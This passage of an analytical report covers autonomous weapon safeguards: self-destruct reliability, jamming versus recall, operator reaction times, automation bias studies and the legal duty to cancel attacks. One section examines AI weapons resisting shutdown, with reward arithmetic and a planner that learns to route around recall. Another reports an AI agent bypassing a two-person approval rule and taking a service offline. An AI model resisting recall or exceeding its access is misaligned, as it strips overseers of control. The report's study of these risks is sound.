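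Self-destruction leaves the least behind, but it requires a working clock, detonator and explosive, and it can injure anyone nearby. Self-neutralisation avoids the explosion, but it leaves the explosive in place, and a passer-by can't see whether it has worked. Self-deactivation has an advantage over both because nothing has to switch on. A mine whose sensor needs electricity stops sensing when its battery runs out, but this may take months, and cold weather or an unusually good battery can delay it further.

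The protocol's strictest rules cover remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft or artillery scatter over an area. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless soldiers fence, mark and monitor the minefield. The protocol sets no numerical limits for scattered anti-vehicle mines and requires these devices on them only "to the extent feasible".

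### How two devices reach one in 1,000

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines and 100 of them, the most the protocol allows, fail to self-destruct. To meet the limit of one working mine after 120 days, the backup may fail in only one of those 100. If the failures are independent:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Two fairly ordinary devices together can therefore reach a level of reliability that would be very hard to reach with one. But the 1% must be the backup's failure rate among mines that failed to self-destruct, which may differ from its rate among all mines.

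Suppose a software fault puts ten of the 1,000 mines into sleep mode. Their clocks stop, so they do not self-destruct. They use almost no power while asleep, so after 120 days their batteries are still nearly full and a footstep can wake them. These ten are among the 100 mines that fail to self-destruct. The backup fails in 1% of the other 90, which adds about 0.9. Almost eleven mines per 1,000 therefore still work, almost eleven times the limit.

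Engineers who tested the devices separately might miss this. They would measure a failure rate of 10% for self-destruction and about 2% for the backup, multiply the two, and expect two working mines per 1,000. To find the other nine, they would have to check whether the mines that failed to self-destruct had flat batteries.

It is easy to make the same error with a drone by counting a timer, a geofence and a lost-link rule as three separate safeguards when they all run on one computer. A single crash can disable all three. A separate timer that cuts power to the fuse adds more protection than a fourth rule on the same computer. This timer should have its own clock, and the fuse should need power to stay armed, so that a flat battery leaves the warhead safe.

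Neither figure in the protocol limits what a mine does while it is active, so a mine that reliably destroys itself on day 30 can still kill a child on day three. The ICRC points out that states first tried restrictions and precautions on anti-personnel mines, then banned them because of their indiscriminate effects. This is a reason to doubt that a self-destruct device can make an otherwise unlawful autonomous weapon acceptable. Such devices are still useful, because a shorter active life reduces the number of people who encounter a live weapon.

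### The M85 in Lebanon

The best field evidence on self-destruct devices comes from the M85, a bomblet of about 300 grams. Its Israeli manufacturer added self-destruction specifically to reduce the number of duds. The M85 does not select targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined bomblets that Israel had fired into southern Lebanon in 2006, in artillery shells carrying 49 each, and compared their findings with results from a Norwegian test range.

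Most sources claimed that fewer than 1% of M85 bomblets failed to explode. British commanders who used them in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. In Norwegian tests in 2006, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed (1.11%). At three sites in Lebanon where the evidence was good enough for firm conclusions, the failure rates were about ten times as high.

| Where | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
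| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 804 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Three sites cannot establish a rate for the whole war. Clearance teams knew about these sites because someone had found duds there, so the sample leaves out any strikes where every bomblet exploded, as King and colleagues acknowledge. They also made choices that lowered their figures, such as leaving out bomblets from shells that had failed to open properly. Including those would have raised the rate for the third site to 25%. One of the three researchers worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears such weapons and opposes their use. But the researchers give the number of duds and shells at each site, so readers can check the arithmetic, and a true rate of 1% at these sites is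 not believable.

The bomblet's design explains much of the result. As an M85 falls, a ribbon unscrews a pin and the bomblet's spin throws a small slide sideways, which arms it and lights a 15-second delay. The bomblet should explode on impact. If it doesn't, the delay should set it off a few seconds later. But a bomblet that fails to arm doesn't light the delay properly, and both systems use the same detonator. As with the sleeping mine, a single fault, here a bent slide or a bad detonator, disables both the main fuse and its backup.

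The tests provided little evidence about the self-destruct device because the impact fuse nearly always worked on the range's hard gravel. Only 35 bomblets armed but failed to explode on impact, and the device worked in 26 of them, or 74%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be 60% or 85%, though earlier Norwegian tests had found 70 to 80%. Without the device, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

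The other 95 duds on the range had never armed. Even a perfect self-destruct device of this design would have left all 95, for a failure rate of just over 1%. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened properly were fully armed, so both the impact fuse and the backup had failed. King and colleagues also found that more powerful firing charges, which spin the bomblets faster, produced more duds. At the highest charge in the Norwegian tests, the dud rate was 1.47%, and some armies have guns that can use a higher charge.

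A dud that has stopped halfway through arming can still explode if it is handled roughly. Some claims about the M85 bomblet treated such duds as safe, and so gave a "hazardous dud rate" of only 0.06%. Testers simulated rough handling by putting unarmed duds from the Norwegian firings into concrete mixers, and 19.4% of the M85s exploded, according to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid. Anyone who designs a drone to "make its warhead safe" should probably run a similar test, because a child or a scrap dealer may pick up the wreck.

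Lithuania has since left the treaty that bans cluster munitions. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) argues that no bomblet on the market or in development changes the conclusions about the M85, although some governments say newer safety devices have solved the problem. The report gives no test results for newer devices, so this is the informed opinion of a campaigning organisation. Its stronger argument is that even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds from the roughly four million bomblets fired into Lebanon.

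Figures for American self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War are much less reliable. POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq* cites a reported dud rate of 0.01%, but also cites other government studies with rates of 7% to over 10%. The U.S. Department of Defense objected to a draft of the GAO (2002) report on these mines, arguing that the auditors had confused mines with other unexploded munitions and so implied too high a failure rate. Because there is no agreement on what counts as a failed mine, these figures can't confirm or refute the findings on the M85.

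The M85's 10% figure should not be applied to drones, because a bomblet has to survive being fired from a cannon, while a drone's electronics undergo less stress and can test themselves in flight. The lesson for drones is that if the main system nearly always works on the range, testers learn almost nothing about the backup. They need to disable the main system on purpose, many times, and see what happens.

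### Jamming or recall

If a weapon stops when it loses its link, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. A jammer may cost far less than the drones it defeats, and it works on all of them at once. UNIDIR adds that commanders would not want their own weapons to be too predictable, since that makes them easier to counter, and a lost-link rule is predictable by design. A weapon that keeps operating without its link avoids this problem, but nobody can call it back, just as nobody could call back the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia.

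A Swedish test in January 2026 shows that armed forces are close to having this choice with cheap drones. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a small drone that flew over a snowy range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by on a continuous link but did not intervene. The test therefore showed that the drone could complete an attack without help, but not what it would do after losing contact.

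Jamming or false signals can still affect a drone that needs no control link if it relies on satellite navigation rather than another method, such as comparing camera images with a stored map. TechRadar calls a drone that needs no link "essentially immune to jamming", but this is true only of its control link. If its navigation is disrupted, the drone could end up in the wrong place with its operators unable to contact it.

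Recalling a weapon can serve military purposes as well as protect civilians. A commander may learn that friendly troops have entered the search area, that the target has gone, or that a ceasefire begins in ten minutes. Letting some weapons continue can also protect civilians. A missile-defence battery that shuts down under jamming leaves a city exposed, and jammed drones may crash into houses. An army whose drones keep stopping may also turn to artillery, which could harm more civilians.

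The balance depends on the place, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a commander launches 100 drones one after another and the enemy jams 60 of them. In open country, the commander would want to recall five, and operators always notice the need in time. If jamming is unrelated to the need for a recall, on average three of those five will be jammed.

| Place | Drones the commander would want to recall | Wanted attacks lost if drones stop when jammed | Unwanted attacks if drones continue when jammed |
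|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 5 in 100 | 57 | 3 |
| Edge of a town | 30 in 100 | 42 | 18 |

Stopping prevents 19 wanted attacks for each unwanted one in open country, but fewer than three at the edge of the town. Many commanders would choose differently in the two places, and a good design would let them. The figures probably make both choices look better than they are, because drones that stop can still crash on someone and real operators miss many reasons for a recall.

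Designers can also let a weapon continue briefly after it loses contact. A drone might fly on for five minutes and then abandon the attack, much as the Hague rule allowed drifting mines an hour. At 100 kilometres an hour it would cover about eight kilometres in that time, so a jammer with a range of five kilometres around the target would not stop it. The serious drawback is that operators could not call off the attack in its last few minutes, when they are most likely to see a bus beside the target.

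Designers could also limit what the weapon may attack when the link fails. It could continue its attack on a warship that an operator has already identified, but stop searching for new targets. Over a town, it could be barred from attacking anything. This makes jamming less useful to the enemy while still restricting the weapon. But it adds modes that the crew has to remember, and confusion about modes has already contributed to accidents with Patriot and the Navy's boats.

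No design guarantees both that a weapon will keep working when jammed and that its operators can recall it. Operators can send a stop command on several frequencies, and a drone can receive it without transmitting and revealing its position, but the command will not arrive if the enemy blocks every frequency. The weapon must then either continue or stop without a signal. Where civilians are likely to be present, it should stop, unless stopping would endanger more of them.

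### Could a weapon resist being switched off?

All these safeguards depend on the weapon carrying out the response. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that a weapon with learned software might resist shutdown. In their scenario, commanders recall an autonomous unit after a situation calms down, but the unit treats the recall as contrary to its objective to "defend at all costs" and carries on.

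The theory behind this comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues, which Colijn and Podar cite. Suppose training gives a system one point for each target it destroys, and it can expect three more points if it stays active. Obeying a recall earns nothing, so a system that only maximises points does better by ignoring the recall. Its designers could award points for obeying, but the amount is hard to set. If obeying earns two points, the system still does better by disobeying, and if it earns five, the system may do better by alarming its operators into recalling it.

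The reasoning is sound for a system that can foresee a recall and affect whether it happens. It doesn't apply to a program that only classifies trucks, because that program doesn't plan and can't control the radio. An ordinary program without machine learning would also behave as the scenario describes if its programmers had ranked the order to defend above the order to return, and correcting that ranking would solve the problem.

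Colijn and Podar give no example of a weapon resisting shutdown, in use or in tests, and no documented weapons accident involves such resistance. Their summary table still states the risk as fact, "AI resists shutdown", which goes well beyond their evidence. Findings about other AI systems would matter more for a weapon whose software plans its own missions than for one with a simple recogniser.

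A milder version of the problem seems more likely, and it could go unnoticed. Suppose engineers train a drone's route planner in simulation, and some drones lose points because operators recall them. The planner may learn to route drones behind hills, where recalls do not arrive, simply because those flights scored higher. Testers could look for this by running the trained planner and an ordinary autopilot on the same missions and comparing how often each loses contact.

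The strongest protection is a stop device that the learned software cannot control. If a separate circuit receives the stop command and cuts power to the fuse, the software cannot prevent it. But if the software also chooses the route, it can still fly the weapon out of range of the command, so the circuit needs its own timer to cut the power if no command arrives.

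## How operators notice a fault and intervene

A built-in safeguard responds only to conditions its designers foresaw, whereas an operator can stop a weapon for a reason nobody programmed, such as a wedding procession on the road below. To do so, the operator must notice the problem in time and have a way to act. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes this human role as a fail-safe. An operator cannot prevent every failure, because the first sign of a fault may be a mistaken attack, but can limit the damage that follows.

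### Damage before a human can correct it

Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do if it failed, before a human could correct it. It depends on the warhead, the kind of target, the surroundings, the speed of attack, the ammunition, the range, and the time from failure to correction. Because a software fault can affect every copy of a weapon, he also adds up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at one time.

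He compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, assuming that all four use the same sensor and software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator already knows or suspects is there. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. The other two are hypothetical drones that each carry several missiles. One needs a human's approval before each shot, and the other doesn't. If the software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, a Harpy is more likely than a HARM to find a wrong target, but each can hit only one target. The drone that doesn't need approval can keep attacking until it has no missiles left.

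Damage potential doesn't include how likely a failure is. A weapon that fails once in a million attacks could have the same damage potential as one that fails every week, so Scharre counts probability as the other part of risk. But a commander who doesn't know the failure rate will usually know how many missiles the weapon carries and how far it can fly. The time a human needs to correct a failure is the hardest quantity to estimate.

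### The time budget

An operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and send a command, and the command then has to take effect. In an invented example, a weapon attacks every six seconds. After its first wrong attack, the operator takes eight seconds to notice and five to decide. The command takes one more second to arrive and work:

8 + 5 + 1 = 14 seconds

The weapon attacks again at six and twelve seconds, then stops before the attack due at eighteen. So two further attacks can occur even when the operator does nothing wrong. The table shows how the result changes with other arrangements.

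| Arrangement | Seconds until the weapon stops | Further attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One operator watches one weapon | 14 | 2 |
| An alarm cuts noticing to 2 seconds | 8 | 1 |
| The alarm, plus a standing order to stop first and investigate later, which cuts deciding to 2 seconds | 5 | 0 |
| No alarm, and the operator needs permission, which takes 60 seconds | 74 | 12 |

In this example, the alarm and the standing order save much more time than a faster radio would. Even if the command arrived instantly, there would still be a 13-second delay and two further attacks.

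A command that only blocks new launches does not stop missiles already in the air. Suppose each missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, and the operator notices the mistake only when the first one lands. The weapon will have launched three more by then, and will launch another two in the next 14 seconds.

Scharre recounts a case from the Kosovo war that gives a rough idea of how quickly operators react. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched an AGM-130, a missile that an officer steers by video, at a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

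The officer therefore took about nine seconds to notice and decide, leaving three seconds for the missile to turn away. Someone who only monitors a weapon would probably need longer, because this officer was already steering a single missile and watching its video.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy proposal, asks Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defences that have to react faster. ARI is right that an operator without a few seconds to think can end up approving attacks without judging them, but five seconds would have been too short for the officer over Serbia. A fixed period also would not help an operator who is looking at another screen when it starts.

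### A procedure for the crew

The procedure below is a sketch, not official doctrine, and a crew would have to adapt it to its weapon.

1. **Recognise the signs.** The weapon tracks or attacks something outside its orders, leaves its area, keeps changing its classification of one object, shows a mode that nobody selected, or fails to acknowledge a command. One sign is enough to act on.
2. **Hold fire.** The operator sends a single command that blocks new attacks, then checks that the weapon has confirmed it.
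3. **Cut off or redirect the attack under way.** The operator aborts the munition or steers it to an empty place that the crew chose before launch. Cutting the power is a last resort for anything flying over houses.
4. **Stop others of the same type.** Every weapon with the same software holds fire until someone has ruled out a shared fault.
5. **Warn those in danger.** The crew tells friendly troops, aircraft and, where possible, civilians where the weapon is, how long it can keep moving and whether its warhead is live.
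6. **Report.** The crew tells its headquarters the time, place, mode and software version, what the weapon attacked, and which commands it obeyed or ignored. The weapon stays off until someone with authority clears it.

A crew of two can do some of these steps at the same time, with one person handling the weapon while the other gives the warnings. A lone operator should first make the weapon hold fire, because it could attack again during any other step.

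Anyone on the crew should be able to order the weapon to hold fire, but only the commander should be able to restart it. In the invented example, waiting a minute for permission allows ten more attacks. The superior on the radio usually knows less than the operator, who has to spend part of that minute describing the screen. Operators who expect punishment for a needless stop will hesitate even if they have formal authority to order one.

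There are two exceptions, where stopping a weapon can itself be dangerous. The first is missile defence. If a crew stops its launchers by mistake, a missile may get through, so the commander should decide before the battle which signs justify a stop and whether to stop one launcher or all of them. The second is stopping every weapon of one type, which could expose a whole army. An operator might be allowed to pause them all for two minutes while a senior officer decides what to do, although an enemy who learned to trigger the pause could attack during it.

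Operators also need a reliable way to send the stop command to the weapon. Scharre points out that crews supervise today's defensive weapons over wired connections from the same ship, base or vehicle, and can physically disable them. A remote supervisor depends on radio and software, and a hacker who makes the weapon misbehave may also be able to block the stop command.

### A standby pilot, a veto or no link

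In the Swedish test of January 2026, a drone bombed an armoured vehicle. The standby pilot had a live link to the drone but never took over. TechRadar reports that a person pressed a button to start the exercise, which was part of a loitering-munition programme run by BAE Systems Bofors. The company's release doesn't mention the strike. Scaleout, which supplied the onboard AI, describes tests at −18 °C in Karlskoga, Sweden, of a drone that did all its computing on board. This is probably the same work.

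Because the pilot never intervened, the test doesn't show how quickly a pilot could have noticed a wrong target or whether the takeover would have worked. To find out, the organisers would have to introduce a fault without telling the pilot. Pilots also stood by at a British test of an eight-vehicle swarm on 28 April 2026, according to Janes. In operations, AI would control that swarm, but humans would decide on any use of lethal force. If an army flies such drones without standby pilots, it can't assume that the safety record from the trials still applies.

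A standby pilot can stop the attack and fly the drone somewhere safer. A supervisor with a veto can often only stop the attack, but needs less skill and may be able to watch more than one weapon. With a veto, the attack goes ahead if the supervisor is distracted, confused or dead. A veto is also useless if the weapon acts faster than a person can. Scharre compares this to letting an inattentive passenger grab the steering wheel at motorway speed in dense traffic.

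If a weapon needs approval for each attack, it does not attack while its operator is distracted. The American C-RAM, which protects bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, works this way. Its computer tracks incoming rounds and marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar bomb, and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, before pressing the button. Because a human authorises each engagement, C-RAM used this way is not an autonomous weapon under the standard definition.

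Scharre considers this mixture of automatic and human checks the best approach when there is time for it. His argument is convincing, since the checks make it hard for a single mistake to turn into a series. But he relies on a description of the design and one operator's account, not on a comparison of accident rates.

Without a communications link to the weapon, the operator can only warn people and stop launching more weapons, and even that may come too late. If a crew launches one munition a minute and learns of a wrong strike after 20 minutes, about 20 more are already in the air. For such weapons, nearly all useful intervention has to happen before launch, for example by planning to launch in stages.

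Evidence from outside war also suggests that these arrangements matter. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 documented failures in interactions between people and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or making purchases. It found that what people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did between the points where it involved them, not only on the underlying model.

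In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug but took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. It had inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. An approval rule for a weapon should therefore be enforced by something the weapon's own software cannot bypass. This and the other incidents come from public databases that record failures and controversies, so they can't show how often agents fail or how often supervisors prevent failures.

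### How far people trust the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them. It is the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

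People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among those with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful.

The pattern is plausible, but half of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than the 2.5 they would get by guessing, and someone who is guessing may be sensible to take advice. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how easily a machine can influence people than of how often they trust it too much.

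Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring misplaced trust. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

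Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for civilians, but the difference in rates remained after adjusting for this.

Military training may explain the difference, but so may the kind of person who goes to West Point, or the three years between the surveys, when AI became much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove the cause. Cadets answering a survey for a tiny amount of course credit are also under much less stress than a crew in battle.

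Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to interpret because they count advice as followed only if a person switched to it, so someone who was right from the start and kept the answer apparently counts as having rejected it. Of the cadets' 516 trials, 229 counted as rejections of correct advice, but only about half of the 516 should have had correct advice. If all of these were real refusals, cadets refused correct advice nearly nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe.

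### Losing attention, and watching many weapons

In both experiments, participants had to answer within seconds on every trial, so they had no time to become bored. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon may watch it work properly for hours and then have to notice a fault that triggers no alarm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test this kind of error.

Research on other machines suggests that good performance makes supervision harder. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people wrongly trusted consistently accurate automation more often than automation whose accuracy varied. In some of the incidents Wang and colleagues describe, people stopped supervising an agent while it was still working as expected. If an army halves its weapon's error rate, accidents may therefore fall by less than half, because the crew may catch a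 smaller share of the remaining errors.

Faults are harder to notice and correct when one person controls several weapons. Prus reports in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that a single operator commanded three strike drones against three targets in Florida on 13 January 2026. The claim comes from Auterion, which ran the demonstration. It suggests that one person can direct three successful attacks, but noticing that one of three drones has chosen the wrong target is harder.

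The weapon in the earlier example attacks every six seconds. If an operator watches each such weapon's video for nine seconds in turn, then in the worst case a weapon makes its first wrong attack just after the operator has looked away.

| Weapons per operator | Wait before the operator looks again | Total with the 14-second reaction | Further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 14 seconds | 2 |
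| 3 | 18 seconds | 32 seconds | 5 |
| 8 | 63 seconds | 77 seconds | 12 |

When one person supervises eight weapons, the delay is about as harmful as asking for permission. An alarm could direct the operator to the faulty weapon, but only if it detects the fault. A weapon that classifies a bus as an armoured vehicle with high confidence will not raise an alarm. An army that wants one person to supervise eight weapons should therefore make them attack more slowly or at different times.

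### Displays and training that may help

The best-supported design measure is to make operators check the machine's answer themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the advice and verify it independently. For example, a display could show the camera image and ask the operator to identify the object before revealing how the weapon labeled it. Participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer first, so supervisors who see the machine's label immediately might trust it more than those participants did. However, an independent check takes several seconds.

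Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, an operator who reads "tank: gun barrel detected" on a screen may feel reassured and not look for the barrel, even though they should.

Telling trained people how thoroughly a machine has been tested influences their decisions. When Kahn and colleagues described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, cadets switched in 8.5% of trials, against 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to civilians. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate in the experiment, so the cadets were responding only to the description. Giving operators this information is useful only if it is true for the conditions that day.

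During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control room had some 2,000 alarms, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown that a cooling valve was closed. Scharre recounts that operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to find another that had stuck open and whose indicator had failed. A weapon's mode and hold-fire status should therefore each have a prominent display that nothing can cover, and a separate sensor should confirm both.

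Larwood and colleagues propose a way to stop a display from flickering. If a light turns green above 50% and red below, tiny changes around 50% make it switch back and forth. Designers can require a larger change before it switches, for example up to 55% for green and down to 45% for red. The light will then sometimes be slow to show a real change. Larwood and colleagues offer this as an engineering proposal and have not tested it on operators.

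The evidence that training helps is weaker than it looks. The cadets did better, but nobody randomly assigned people to a course on AI and then tested them with a failing weapon. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run in a simulator, where instructors could insert faults at unexpected times and record how long each crew takes to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the weapon. Those times would also replace the guesses in the time budget.

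### When intervention makes matters worse

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. Within eleven seconds they had correctly identified the problem, and the aircraft was still flying normally. But they then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. A drone operator who suddenly takes manual control could make the same kind of mistake, so the first response should usually be a simple, practised one, such as holding fire.

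People can also override a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and feels no harmful emotions, and that no such soldier exists. This is a good reply to the assumption that human judgement is always better. But a supervisor who is no better than the machine overall can still be useful if they catch some errors that it misses.

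Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, identified a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Using knowledge that the computer lacked, he thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, apparently disregarded correct information from their computer.

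One design that would help in both situations requires authorization from both the human and the machine before an attack, and lets either one stop it. This would also prevent some justified attacks. If 20 of 1,000 planned attacks are wrong, a supervisor who stops half of those and 5% of the rest prevents ten wrong attacks and 49 justified ones. A commander might gladly accept this over a town, but for a missile-defence battery, each of those 49 stopped attacks could let a missile hit the people the battery protects.

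When there is very little time, a human may only add errors. Scharre gives the example of chess, in which teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but not with only 30 to 60 seconds per move. He compares this to defending against a mass attack of missiles and rockets. In such an attack, the crew can do more good by deciding when to switch automatic mode on and off than by trying to judge each shot.

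## The duty to cancel or suspend an attack under way

The law may require an operator to stop a weapon that has picked the wrong target. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Cancelling ends the attack, while suspending it lets the attacker resume if the problem goes away.

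Summaries of this duty often mention only excessive harm. Jensen describes it that way, as does *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013). Schmitt and Thurnher both taught law at the US Naval War College and oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. For malfunctions, however, the first ground, that the target is not a lawful one, probably matters most. If a weapon mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, its operator must stop the attack however valuable a real troop carrier would have been.

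According to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, it remains partly unclear or disputed how to interpret humanitarian law for autonomous weapons. For the duty to cancel, the first difficulties are what "apparent" and "attack" mean.

### Apparent to whom?

Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the next paragraph, which sets out the duty to cancel or suspend, doesn't specify who has that duty. The natural reading is that it covers anyone who can stop the attack, including an operator who had no part in planning it. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes a similar view of the duty to verify targets. It states, as Jensen reports, that people other than the planners must also take appropriate steps if they learn that a target may be protected.

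The person who sees a reason to stop an attack often cannot stop it. A soldier on a hill may see children climbing into a truck while the operator, 50 kilometres away, sees only the truck. The operator has not ignored anything apparent to them, but the soldier must report the children, and the army needs a channel that gets the report to the right operator in time. An army that chose not to build one would have a weak excuse if it said its operators did not know.

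"Apparent" suggests more than a vague suspicion and less than certainty. Schmitt and Thurnher discuss a similar threshold for doubt about whether a person is a civilian, holding that an attacker must refrain when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. Their test fits the suspension of an attack under way well, since an operator can pause the weapon, look again and then resume or cancel.

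It is harder to say whether a sensor reading makes something apparent. Machines have no legal duties, so a reading that stays in the weapon's memory is not apparent to anyone with a duty to cancel or suspend the attack. But an operator can't escape that duty by not looking at a warning on the screen. Suchman, an anthropologist, points out that military rules, unlike the rules in a computer program, always need interpretation in a specific situation. On her view, a reading such as "bus, 40%" also needs interpretation by someone who knows the situation, for example that the school day has just ended.

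The duty to cancel or suspend an attack could reward an army for designing a weapon that does not report its uncertainty. The duties that apply before launch largely prevent this. Schmitt and Thurnher write that if civilian aircraft might be present, it would clearly be unlawful to use a weapon that can tell them from military aircraft with the relevant sensors switched off. By the same reasoning, if an army could easily make a weapon hold fire when it estimates a 40% chance that its target is a bus, or show that estimate to its operator, it should do so.

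### One strike or the whole mission

Suppose a commander sends twelve loitering munitions to search a valley for military trucks, and a bus stops beside one of the trucks. If "attack" means the strike on that truck, the operator must cancel that strike but may let the other eleven continue. If it means the whole mission, the commander might argue that destroying twelve trucks is worth the harm to one bus, and so let all twelve strikes go ahead.

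The ICRC lets an attacker assess linked strikes together but insists that the attack as a whole must be "a finite event with defined limits", so a commander cannot treat a month of unrelated strikes as one attack. If the twelve trucks belong to one convoy, a commander could still argue that the harm to the bus should be weighed against the advantage of destroying all of them. Even then, the operator could wait until the bus has driven on and strike the truck a minute later. The duty to take feasible precautions would require this, whether or not the harm to the bus would be excessive.

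Under the narrow reading, each strike is a separate attack that begins only when the weapon selects a target. A commander who learns that the whole search area is wrong could then say that no attack is under way yet. The ICRC avoids this problem by holding that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, so the duty to cancel lasts for as long as the weapon is searching.

It makes sense to apply the duty both to each strike and to the whole group of munitions, and to let the reason for stopping determine how much must stop. A bus beside one truck affects only the strike on that truck, while a map error that puts a refugee camp inside the search area affects all twelve munitions.

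### The case against weapons that nobody can recall

Some weapons have no link to their operators, or lose it to jamming. The argument that using them is always unlawful has four steps:

1. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.
2. The attacker must therefore keep the ability to do so until the weapon strikes.
3. Nobody can cancel or suspend the attack of a weapon that cannot be recalled.
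4. Using such a weapon is therefore unlawful.

The first step restates the treaty. The argument depends on the second, because a duty to act when something becomes apparent does not obviously include a duty to remain able to act. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the campaign group Article 36, comes close to asserting a duty to remain able to act, writing that an attacker "must be in a position to" assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. There is good reason to agree, since an attacker could otherwise avoid the duty to suspend or cancel by cutting the radio link.

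Under the treaty, an attack "shall be cancelled", without qualification, but the ICRC gives the customary rule as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend it. An attacker who fails to recall a weapon because recall is impossible therefore hasn't breached the customary rule.

The comparison with older weapons is a more damaging reply. Nobody can call back an artillery shell or most missiles, yet few people think that all of them are illegal. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who write that the inability to abort an attack after launch has been the essence of projectile weapons "since the first time a human hurled a rock in anger". If the second step were true without exception, it would outlaw all such weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher's general principle that the law may not hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than weapons operated by humans would support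 this reply.

### Why hours are different from seconds

Defenders of the argument can answer that circumstances have little time to change while a shell is in flight, but plenty while a weapon searches for hours. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour there is a 2% chance of a change in a valley that would make the attack unlawful, such as the arrival of refugees. The chance of such a change is about 0.02% during a shell's 30-second flight and about 6% during a munition's three-hour search.

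Shell: 0.02 × 30/3,600 ≈ 0.00017, or one in 6,000

Munition: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059, or one in 17

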